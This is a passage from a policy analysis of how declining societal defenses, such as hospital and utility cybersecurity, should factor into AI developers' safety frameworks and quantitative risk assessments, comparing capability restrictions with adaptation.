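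Before its models reached these levels, OpenAI expected well-run defenses to stop some of the attacks. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Models could also work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks more practical. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quoted a reassurance that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". The FortiGate campaign began the next month, against poorly defended targets.

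### Baselines that can hide a decline

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and without advanced AI. It gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. This specifies the attacker's tools but not whether the defenses are those of 2021 or today's.

Suppose criminals using 2021 tools once had a 1% chance of shutting down a region's hospitals, years of neglected defenses have raised that to 15%, and AI now raises it to 30%. AI has doubled the risk, but a reviewer applying OpenAI's "net new" test might decide that the harm no longer qualifies, because criminals have a fair chance of causing it without AI. Meta's 2025 framework has a similar problem because its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful outcome. OpenAI's test is somewhat safer because it also covers outcomes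 that AI makes possible on a new scale, for a new kind of attacker or at a new cost.

Another test does depend directly on defenders. OpenAI tracks a harm only if people would feel it immediately or could not feasibly remedy it. A loss of emergency staff could make more harms infeasible to remedy and so add to the list of harms OpenAI tracks. OpenAI reviews this list periodically and when it learns significant new information, which could include such a loss.

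The companies already adjust for one outside change, their rivals' behavior. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. It dropped the promise, arguing that the world might become less safe if a careful company paused while careless ones went ahead.

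A rival's release and a weakened hospital system can both raise the risk of catastrophe, but they have opposite implications for safeguards. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a developer may achieve less by strengthening the safeguards on its own model. The same safeguards may prevent more harm when defenses weaken, because people have less protection from other sources if the model is misused.

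### Would a decline prompt a review?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides one way to take defenders into account. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For example, it could write that the risk is acceptable as long as most hospitals patch serious flaws within a month. If that stopped being true, the company would have grounds to reconsider.

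OpenAI might not notice if defenses weakened. For models that come under EU rules, it promises to update its safety report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples are changes in the model, riskier uses of it and serious incidents. It also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Weaker defenses don't change a model's capabilities, so the six-month check can miss the decline unless somebody has separately noticed it.

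OpenAI assesses its framework as a whole at least once a year. The factors it lists for this review include new laws, new capabilities, better safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The list is open-ended but doesn't include the state of society's defenses. A wave of attacks on weakened hospitals would probably count as an incident affecting the industry, but only after the harm had begun.

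Anthropic has shown that a company can revise a framework quickly, issuing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The May version revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for updates on individual models between regular reports (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess how capabilities, routes to harm and active safeguards fit together, would be a natural place to record a decline in outside defenses. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the company plans to identify the most worrying threats and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. That helps the defender but does not tighten a model's safeguards when the defender gets weaker.

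Google DeepMind held in 2025 that capability thresholds should change as society's infrastructure adapts. Shah and colleagues describe "societal readiness" measures, such as using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, that could prevent severe harm even when attackers have dangerous capabilities. If these measures work, a developer could reasonably raise its thresholds and release more capable models with fewer restrictions. The same reasoning applies when defenses weaken, although the word "adapts" and the patching example both suggest improvement. A developer that raises a threshold after hospitals improve their defenses should lower it again if the hospitals let those defenses lapse.

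A company that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to look for evidence that defenses have strengthened but no such reason to look for evidence that they have weakened, so the two are unlikely to get equal attention. Lowering a threshold could also mean restricting a product that customers already depend on. If anyone can download a model's weights, lowering the threshold after release may be too late, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people run. The original threshold for those models has to allow for future declines in defenses.

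OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported after the breach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises that the revision will better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". That phrase probably refers to where OpenAI trains and runs its models, since most of the announcement is about the company's own research systems, but it could include the condition of outside defenses.

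### What the EU and US states require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. It comes closer than the company frameworks to naming the defender. Its list of risk sources that developers should consider includes the offense-defense balance, which covers the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse a model. Koessler and colleagues found much the same factors missing from capability thresholds. OpenAI's practice of recording when its reasons might stop holding also follows from the code.

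A developer that signs the code therefore has reason to treat a large decline in defenses as relevant, and a regulator could ask why it hadn't. But the code leaves the developer to judge how far defenses must fall before a new assessment is due, and who should monitor them.

California's law defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model might materially contribute to, so a decline in defenses could turn an acceptable model into a catastrophic risk. The law's procedures focus more narrowly on the model. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and must review it at least once a year. They don't have to track the condition of hospitals, utilities or health agencies. New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach closely. Both laws mainly require developers to disclose and follow their own plans, so a framework that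 ignores the defender can still be lawful.

OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that applies relevant parts of that framework to legal requirements. If the *Preparedness Framework* leaves out weakening defenses, the *Frontier Governance Framework* is likely to leave them out too, unless regulators object.

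### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that AI safety is not a property of a model. One of their examples is *phishing*, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to steal a password. The text may be no different from that of an ordinary business email. The message is harmful because of its link and the sender's purpose, and a model asked only to write the text has no information about either. They concluded that most defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email filters.

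Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law and policy, replied that safety is sometimes a property of a model. This is easiest to see at the extremes. A model that can only sort photographs won't help anyone attack a power grid, however badly the grid's owners defend it. At the other extreme, if no realistic defense could stop what a model makes possible, changing the defender would hardly reduce the danger.

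The contest function used earlier gives a rough way to reconcile the two views. With $m = 2$ and a 10% limit on the chance of a successful attack, the capability needed to reach the limit was 33 against a defense of 100 and 20 against a defense of 60. If real defenses always stay between 60 and 100, a model below 20 is within the limit everywhere and a model above 33 is outside it everywhere, so a developer can judge the safety of these models from capability alone. Between 20 and 33, whether a model is acceptable depends on the defense it faces, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

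How often O'Keefe is right therefore depends on how much defenses vary. The defenses of a well-run bank and a small water utility may differ so much that many models fall in the disputed range. Defenses may vary less against a new pathogen for which no country has a vaccine or treatment, and a capability threshold is a better guide there. This may be one reason why paying less attention to the defender is a smaller mistake in biology than in cybersecurity.

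### What developers can reasonably be asked to know

The best argument for the current approach is that a developer can test a model but can neither measure nor control a whole society. It can test a model on a cyber range before release and repeat the test on the next model, but no similar test exists for a country. Members of Congress have access to federal auditors and still don't know how much the cuts at CISA have reduced protection, and the best-known index of health preparedness seemed to fail in the first months of COVID-19. A popular model also has users and potential victims in many countries, so a developer has no single defense to measure.

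Companies could also abuse a framework that takes the defender into account. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits based on risk estimates give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company under pressure to release a model could argue that improving cyber defenses had made the model's capabilities less dangerous. A fixed capability threshold is cruder but harder to argue away, a considerable advantage when the company making the judgment profits from the result.

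Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also places responsibility on the developer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that AI's risks depend on the people who build it and "the societies that govern it". But when discussing whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, he points to the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. A company can change its safeguards and tests, but they are imperfect, and when they fail, the harm depends on the target's defenses.

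Developers' lack of control over defenses is a weaker excuse for leaving them out of safety frameworks than the lack of measurement. Developers don't control their rivals either, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both account for rivals' behavior. Developers also don't need a precise measurement to recognize signs that defenses are weakening. OpenAI already uses outside research and market analyses in its risk assessments, and CISA's decision to stop offering free security assessments was public. A developer could treat such an event as a reason to reassess a model, even before there is an agreed way to estimate the decline in defenses. Abuse is also much less of a concern here, because a company gains little by exaggerating the weakness of its customers' defenses if the result is stricter limits on its own product.

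## How should a risk assessment model defensive decline?

If a country's water utilities lose their security staff, an assessor needs to work out how much the risk from a given AI model has changed. This requires measuring the utilities' defenses on at least two dates and using a risk model in which the strength of those defenses can change. Researchers have started work on both, mostly in separate projects.

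### Measuring a country's defenses

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of Gandhi and colleagues sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. The table gives some of their suggestions for two kinds of risk.

| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online, share of businesses that had a cyber incident | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, presence of terrorist groups |
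| Coping capacity | Patch adoption rates, number of security professionals | Stockpiles of medicines, training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Supply of new security staff, standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders, long-term emergency planning |

The categories overlap. A shortage of hospital beds makes a population more vulnerable and also limits the response to an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur without any meaningful response, which would have separated the two, but decided the definition would be too hard to apply.

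Coping capacity is probably the category to watch for sudden decline, because patch rates and staff numbers can drop within months. Infant mortality and internet use change slowly, and a long-term plan can stay officially in force after the people responsible for it have left.

The Australian trial used public data and produced no overall score. Some of its figures support opposite conclusions. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, put Australia in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices that year. The 15% figure is the better guide to defensive capacity because it describes what organizations do, while a national ranking may mostly reflect whether a country has the right laws and agencies.

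Other indicators in the trial are only loosely related to what they should measure. Gandhi and colleagues used the 1.8 million Australian developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of security professionals. They also report that the AI model Claude graded an Australian health emergency plan B− against a NATO standard. That grade would be hard to compare with one from a later year, because a newer version of Claude might grade more harshly.

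Gandhi and colleagues call the framework a point-in-time assessment and say it should be only a preliminary input to a broader assessment. Repeated measurements would show whether scores are rising or falling, even without a baseline, but not how a five-point drop changes an attacker's chance of success. Health preparedness scores had a mixed record during COVID-19, which is a reason not to assume a close link between scores and outcomes. A risk model needs measures of performance, such as how many minutes a security team takes to isolate an infected machine or how many days a health agency takes to recognize an outbreak.

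The framework could also inform safeguards. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer might make a model refuse requests more readily if a country's cyber resilience is low. Applying this only in that country would do little against attackers abroad. The FortiGate attacker reached devices in more than 55 countries, so a developer would have to apply the stricter setting wherever attackers might be.

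### From a scenario to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for turning a description of an attack into an estimate of harm. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The example lists in the methodology give 560 possible combinations, far too many to model. The nine scenarios in the cyber study range from amateurs sending deceptive emails to a state stealing secrets.

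The second step breaks each scenario into four factors:

$$\text{Expected yearly harm} = N \times F \times P \times H$$

$N$ is the number of attackers, $F$ the number of attempts each makes per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $H$ the harm from each success. $P$ is itself a product, because the attacker must get through a series of stages, such as gaining entry and then moving through the network.

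The researchers next estimated a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident reports, police data and case studies. They asked a specialist to check each scenario. As a test, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

In the fourth step, the assessor picks tests of AI ability that are relevant to each factor. The cyber study used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks. In the fifth step, the assessor links the benchmarks to the factors by asking experts to imagine that a certain task is the hardest an AI model can reliably do. The experts then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given stage. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. Afterward, the experts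 discuss their answers and revise them.

This work can take up to a month part-time for a single scenario. Nine cybersecurity experts did it for one scenario, and for the rest, the researchers had AI models play experts with different backgrounds.

The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses, which an assessor can compare with a risk threshold.

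In a made-up case, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI raises these figures to 60 groups, six attempts, 8% and $2.5 million, the expected loss more than triples to $72 million, although no single factor doubles.

In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without it, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. Models have improved so much since 2025 that the second estimate may now be more relevant. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In the espionage scenario, for example, the best AI of the time appeared to reduce the risk. They attribute this partly to an artifact of the method, because the AI "experts" gave narrower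 ranges than the baseline had, which pulled down the average.

### Where the defender enters

The cyber study treats defense strength as a property of the target. It has separate scenarios for small and large companies, and for small and large infrastructure sites, partly to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. It found little sign of this for ransomware, where the estimated number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones.

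The baseline also depends on defense, because its historical success rates come mostly from the previous two or three years and reflect how well organizations defended themselves then. Those rates no longer fit a water utility that has since lost its only security specialist. When experts estimate how much AI helps at each stage, the method also has them consider which defenses would still work against a more capable model.

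After that, the defense stays fixed. The cyber study leaves out how defenders might respond to AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt it faster. Murray and colleagues describe this as leaving out an improvement in defense, which would make their estimates too high. But a fixed defense also leaves out decline, so the estimates would be too low for a defender who is getting weaker.

This problem looks fixable. Tests of the AI estimators varied the strength of the defender as well as the attacker, and the estimates moved in the expected direction. An assessor could therefore run each scenario at several levels of defense without another month of expert time. Human experts should still check at least the weakest level, where historical data are least informative.

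An *attack-defense tree*, a diagram that pairs steps in an attack with countermeasures, is a simple way to represent a defense explicitly. *Continuous Quantitative Risk Management in Smart Grids Using Attack Defense Trees* multiplies the chance that a step succeeds by the chance that the countermeasure fails. If a step would succeed 60% of the time without opposition and the countermeasure works 80% of the time, the attacker gets through 12% of the time. If the countermeasure works only 60% of the time, the attacker's success rate doubles to 24%. The tree can also include attacks on the countermeasure, such as a break-in that disables the alarm system first.

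Neither approach handles catastrophes well. Because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average harm, Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. They recommend modeling those risks separately. A decline in defenses, such as backups that stop working, might add little to the average loss but greatly raise the chance of a very bad year.

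### Networks with defensive nodes

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. The methodology above uses one to combine its estimates. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose giving defenders their own nodes.

The researchers use phishing as an example. Nodes for the attacker include how well AI writes, nodes for the defender include how well an email filter works, and together they determine the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. The researchers suggest measurements that could inform the defensive nodes, such as how long a team takes to contain an intrusion and how often organizations update their detection models. They also include the cost of a defense and the chance that people apply it properly,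 which is useful because a filter that works in a laboratory may be badly set up in a small hospital.

Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others in which AI-written messages tailored to their targets got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing, and an AI model caught about 97% of phishing messages. As a rough illustration, if 3% of messages get past the filter and 54% of those succeed, the attacker succeeds 1.6% of the time. That rises to 10.8% if the filter catches only 80% of messages. With the weaker filter, even ordinary phishing succeeds 2.4% of the time, more often than AI-written phishing did against the stronger one.

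A network can also reason backward from an event to its causes, which could help to detect a decline that nobody has reported. Say an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a utility's monitoring has deteriorated. An intruder then goes unnoticed for a week. If that happens in 30% of intrusions when monitoring is poor and 5% when it is good, the chance that monitoring has deteriorated rises to

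$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 60\%$$

The same network can show how several defenses depend on one cause. An assessor could draw arrows from a single node for staffing to the nodes for patching, monitoring and backups, so that layoffs would weaken all three at once. Murray and colleagues recommend a shared parent node for an attacker's skill, which affects many stages of an attack, but the same structure works equally well for the defender.

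Jackson and colleagues have drawn only an illustrative network, and they acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. They also stress the need to review a network's structure regularly, as well as its numbers. If a hospital moves its records to an outside supplier, for example, updating the node for the hospital's own servers won't help, because the important defense is now the supplier's.

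### Borrowing from engineers

Engineers who design for earthquakes have long had to deal with defenses that deteriorate. They use *fragility curves*, which give the chance that a structure will fail at each level of load, such as each strength of shaking. A common form is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(x/\theta)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the load and $\theta$ is the load at which failure has even odds. The number $\beta$ sets how gradually the chance rises, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. As a bridge corrodes, $\theta$ falls and the whole curve shifts toward lower loads. With $\beta = 0.4$, a load of 60 has a 10% chance of breaking a bridge whose $\theta$ is 100. If corrosion lowers $\theta$ to 70, the same load has a 35% chance.

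The contest function used earlier is a fragility curve with a slightly different shape. The attacker's capability is the load, defensive capacity is the load at which the odds are even, and the exponent $m$ sets the curve's steepness. AI progress increases the load and defensive decline shifts the curve toward lower loads, so either one makes a successful attack more likely.

Testers could measure such curves on cyber ranges. They would run AI models of different strengths against one network, then repeat the tests with a single change, such as missing patches or no security team. The AISI results give only scattered points, because "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy differ in many ways at once. A full curve would show whether a network is near the steep part, where a small decline in defenses matters most. Nobody can run such a test on a whole country's hospitals, so an assessor would have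 to combine curves for a few typical networks with a survey of how many hospitals resemble each one.

### When capability and decline arrive together

Measuring both sides on a logarithmic scale makes it easier to compare a gain in capability with a loss of defense. With $a = m \ln A$ for the attacker and $d = m \ln D$ for the defender, the contest function becomes the *logistic* curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

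Only the gap $a - d$ matters, so raising capability by one unit has the same effect as lowering defense by one unit. If $m = 2$, one unit is about 65% more capability or 39% less defensive capacity, close to the 40% decline in the earlier examples.

Suppose an attack has three stages and the attacker starts one unit behind the defender at each (all numbers here are illustrative). The attacker's chance of passing one stage is 0.27, so if the stages are independent, the chance of passing all three is $0.27^3$, or about 2%.

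| | Original defense | One unit less defense |
|---|---|---|
| Original capability | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| One unit more capability | 12.5% | 39% |

Improvements in AI and neglect of the defense together account for the rise from 1.9% to 39%, or about 37 percentage points. Each change alone adds about 10.6 points, so the other 16 arise only when both changes occur. Assigning those 16 points to whichever change came second would make the result depend on the order of the changes. If the defense declined first and AI improved later, AI would appear to have added nearly 27 points, but in the reverse order the 16 points would be attributed to the decline.

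Comparing the risk with and without each change doesn't divide it into shares either. Without the decline, the chance would be 12.5% instead of 39%, a reduction of about 26.5 points. Preventing the new capability would have reduced it by the same amount. The two reductions add up to 53 points, more than the entire risk.

Which change looks larger depends on whether the assessment uses ratios or percentage points. The first change multiplies the chance of success by 6.4 and the second by only 3.1, but the second adds more percentage points. This can mislead someone who follows AI uplift alone. The cyber study measures one kind of uplift as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. In this example, that ratio falls from 6.4 to 3.1 after the defense declines, so AI would seem to matter less even though an attacker with AI is three times as likely to succeed as before.

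Murray and colleagues divide changes in risk among their four factors using *Shapley values*, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of events. Here, capability and decline would each be assigned half of the change. This division is reasonable and can help show which factors deserve attention, but it doesn't measure how much a government would reduce risk by fixing one of them.

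If the government will tolerate a 5% chance, either change alone would exceed the limit, so the government has to prevent or offset both. If it will tolerate 20%, only the two changes together would exceed the limit, so preventing either one is enough. An assessment should therefore report all four cells of the table and leave out the shares.

### Attackers look for weakness

Unlike earthquakes, attackers tend to choose weak targets. This is a problem for any model that estimates threat and vulnerability separately and then multiplies them.

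In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) examined methods based on this formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used to protect infrastructure from terrorists. Cox argued that the formula ignores correlations among its terms, and that these correlations can reverse its ranking of risks.

A small example with exaggerated numbers shows how multiplying attempts by the average success rate can misrank risks. Hospital A's security desk is empty on 50 of 100 nights. A break-in attempt succeeds 80% of the time on those nights and 20% of the time on the others, for an average of 50%. If an attacker makes 50 attempts, multiplying by the average gives 25 break-ins. But an attacker who can tell when the desk is empty makes all 50 attempts on those nights and succeeds 40 times. Hospital B faces 60 attempts, each with a 60% chance of success on any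 night, for 36 break-ins. Using the averages therefore ranks B as the greater risk, even though A has more break-ins.

The Federation of American Scientists offers the formula only as a heuristic, and it is fine for organizing a discussion. Using its result to decide which hospital gets a new security team is much riskier.

An assessor can model the attacker's choice of target by making the share of attempts that each target attracts depend on its weakness:

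$$q_i = \frac{(p_i v_i)^k}{\sum_j (p_j v_j)^k}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of attempts aimed at target $i$, $p_i$ is the attacker's chance of success there, and $v_i$ is what the attacker would gain. The exponent $k$ sets how selective attackers are. At $k = 0$ they choose targets at random, and at very high $k$ they always choose the best prospect.

If two equally valuable water utilities together face ten attempted attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one. Suppose one utility's defenses then decline and the chance of success there rises to 24%. The expected number rises to 1.7 if attackers keep choosing targets at random, 2.0 at $k = 1$, and 2.4 if they all attack the weaker utility. A model that leaves out the choice of target would miss half of the increase in that last case.

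Ignoring how attackers choose targets can also exaggerate the benefit of a repair. If the weak utility strengthens its defenses until an attack has only a 5% chance of success, a model that assumes random targeting predicts 0.75 successful attacks a year. But highly selective attackers would all switch to the other utility and succeed there once a year on average. Once a target is no longer the weakest, further spending on it protects that target but sends attackers elsewhere.

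Weaker defenses may also attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. If attempts rise in proportion to that chance, raising it from 10% to 24% multiplies the expected number of successful attacks by about 5.8 rather than 2.4.

Cox and colleagues recommended two-level models, in which the "defender predicts attacker's best response to defender's own actions" and then chooses a defense accordingly, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* gives the example of an airport deciding whether to install body scanners. A terrorist can see whether the scanners are there before deciding what to do. The airport doesn't know the terrorist's aims and beliefs, so it has to estimate them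 as probabilities.

The weak point of this approach is that nobody knows $k$, and a model of a perfectly rational attacker may be as wrong as one of a random attacker. The FortiGate attacker did move on to softer targets, which suggests that a $k$ of zero is too low for criminals of that kind. But a state set on attacking one particular power station might ignore easier targets. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier, 2019) likewise finds that how defensible a system is depends on whether the threat is adaptive or random, and on how much each side values the assets. An assessor can leave this step out for a natural outbreak, because no attacker is choosing the targets.

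### A procedure for assessors

A risk assessment should begin with a dated list of assumptions about the defense. Each entry should be specific enough to check later, such as "On December 1, 2026, the hospital group isolates an infected machine within 20 minutes on weekdays and has nobody on duty at night," rather than "Hospitals have reasonable security." It should also give its source, the person responsible for checking it, and its expiry date. If nobody has checked an entry by that date, the assessment should treat it as unknown, which usually means planning for a weaker defense than the entry describes.

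The assessor would then run the risk model with the defense held steady, declining and improving, at both today's AI capability and the level expected by the next review. Using the three-stage attack again, with changes of one unit, the results would be:

| Defense by the next review | AI capability unchanged | One unit more capability |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Holds steady | 1.9% | 12.5% |
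| Declines | 12.5% | 39% |

The improving defense in the right-hand column only keeps the risk at its starting level, which illustrates relative decline. The size of each change should come from evidence, such as an approved budget, a vacancy rate or the date a manufacturer will stop issuing patches. The declining case should be plausible, because an assessor can make any model look dangerous by imagining a defense that has collapsed.

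Over longer periods, the model should carry each side's strength over from one year to the next. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attackers and defenders who both invest in AI, and finds that the attacker's advantage in the most damaging events compounds over time. This result is from a theoretical model of the financial system and may not apply elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to reset defense to today's level when calculating next year's risk. Yun and colleagues found a different kind of persistence in data on software flaws. A few flaws take extremely long to patch, so past exposure continues to affect present exposure. The model should therefore not move an agency straight back to the "holds steady" row once it has rehired its staff.

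Failures with a shared cause need a separate calculation. Suppose AI gains one unit, and the defense at each of the three stages is equally likely to gain or lose one. If the stages change independently, the attacker's overall chance of success is 12.5%, the same as if the defense had held steady. If one budget vote decides all three, the chance is the average of 1.9% (all improve) and 39% (all decline), or about 20%. An assessor who looked at the stages one by one would miss this difference, because the odds at each stage are the same in both cases. Assessors can account for it by listing what the defenses have in common, including staff, suppliers, funding and AI models, and letting each of these fail in the simulation.

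The model can also show how soon to review the assessment. In this example, the attacker starts at 1.9% and can gain about 0.46 of a unit before reaching a limit of 5%. A fall of about a fifth in defensive capacity would bring the attacker to that limit. Very roughly, less than three months of AI progress would do the same if capability doubled every eight months, as in AISI's slower estimate for cyber tasks. A yearly review would probably come far too late for a system with so little margin.

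Some events should prompt a review outside the regular schedule. These might include the loss of a key supplier, a failed emergency exercise, a jump in patching times or the release of a much stronger model that anyone can download. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive in time to change course. A rise in staff vacancies is a better trigger than a rise in successful attacks because it can give earlier warning. It will cause some false alarms, but an unnecessary review does far less harm than a missed decline.

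The assessor also has to decide how much to publish. A detailed account of which hospitals have nobody on duty at night would help the people who fund hospitals, but it would also help attackers. In the target-choice formula, publication may raise $k$, because attackers can be more selective when they know more. Secrecy has drawbacks too. Murray and colleagues publish their estimates partly so that other experts can see where they disagree, and a utility that keeps its weaknesses secret may feel less pressure to fix them.

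Attackers can find exposed login pages by scanning the internet, so withholding a count of them protects nobody. Staff schedules, untested backups and the names of suppliers that many hospitals share are harder to discover from outside. An assessor could publish the method, dates and results for large groups of organizations, and send the details to the defenders and their regulator with a deadline for repairs. Even an average may reveal too much if the group has only three or four hospitals.

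## Is it better to strengthen defenses or restrict AI capabilities?

A government that fears AI attacks on its hospitals can try to keep dangerous models away from attackers, or it can make the hospitals harder to attack. Most people who study the question want some of both, but they disagree about which deserves more money and political effort. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls limits on what developers build and release *capability-modifying interventions*. It uses *adaptation* to mean reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Limits hold down the attacker's capability, while adaptation raises the capability an attacker needs or reduces the damage from a successful attack.

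### Why limits on capability lose force

Bernardi and colleagues mainly argue that restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used by 2024. A rule for everyone who can build a model of a certain ability will therefore apply to more and more people, perhaps eventually including hobbyists, and no regulator could watch them all.

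Developers' own safeguards don't solve the problem of misuse. Some developers release models without them, people who have a copy of a model can often remove them cheaply, and thieves may steal models that developers meant to protect. Safeguards also block good uses, as when a model refuses to answer a vaccine researcher's questions about viruses.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on capabilities affect the first two steps. Adaptation affects the later steps through *avoidance* (making dangerous use harder or less attractive), *defense* (making it less likely to succeed) and *remedy* (limiting the consequences).

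Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. The company could make employees' contact details harder to find, require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files, and keep false documents on its servers so that nobody can trust stolen ones. If each measure independently halved the expected harm, all three together would cut it by seven eighths.

Societies have adapted to dangerous technology before. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 because of seat belts, speed limits, drunk-driving laws and safer cars, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But deaths had risen for decades before that, and AI is spreading much faster than cars did.

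Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, makes a related argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes policies aimed at the best models at any given time from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Export controls on chips can limit who trains the best models, because that takes an enormous computing cluster. But they can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement, which may be enough to match the best models of a few years before. The cost of obtaining a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, will therefore keep falling.

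Toner proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner therefore supports limited delay but objects to trying to prevent a capability from ever spreading.

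Kapoor and Narayanan go further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposing what they call extraordinary government intervention, which tends to act on harms that haven't happened yet, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking. They also warn that restriction depends on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed.

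Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws for years. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. This is a good precedent for software companies with engineers who can act on the results, but a poor one for a water utility where one employee handles security part-time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the US government is bad at the slow, cooperative work that resilience requires. That is a serious concession, because the same government recently cut the defenses it would have to build up.

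### How long is the buffer?

The delay before downloadable models catch up with leading closed models helps only if defenders can do something useful in that time. AISI measured the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It was about four months on short tasks and seven on simulated networks, though AISI considers the simulated-network result weaker evidence. The delay could be longer for Mythos Preview, which made an unusually large jump.

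Some defensive work fits into four to seven months, but much of it doesn't.

| Defensive work | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Fully fixing a flaw that attackers are known to use | 43 days at the median (Verizon) |
| Patching in general | 243 days on average (Healey) |
| Replacing old versions of Windows in England's health service | Still unfinished in 2017, three years after the government's warning |
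| Rebuilding CISA | About 250 recruits awaiting clearance 20 months after the cuts began |
| Vaccinating Russian adults against diphtheria | Three years, using an existing network of clinics |

These cases are well documented but not a representative sample, and some of the work might go faster in an emergency. Still, a buffer of a few months is realistically enough time to close an exposed login page, but probably not to rebuild an agency.

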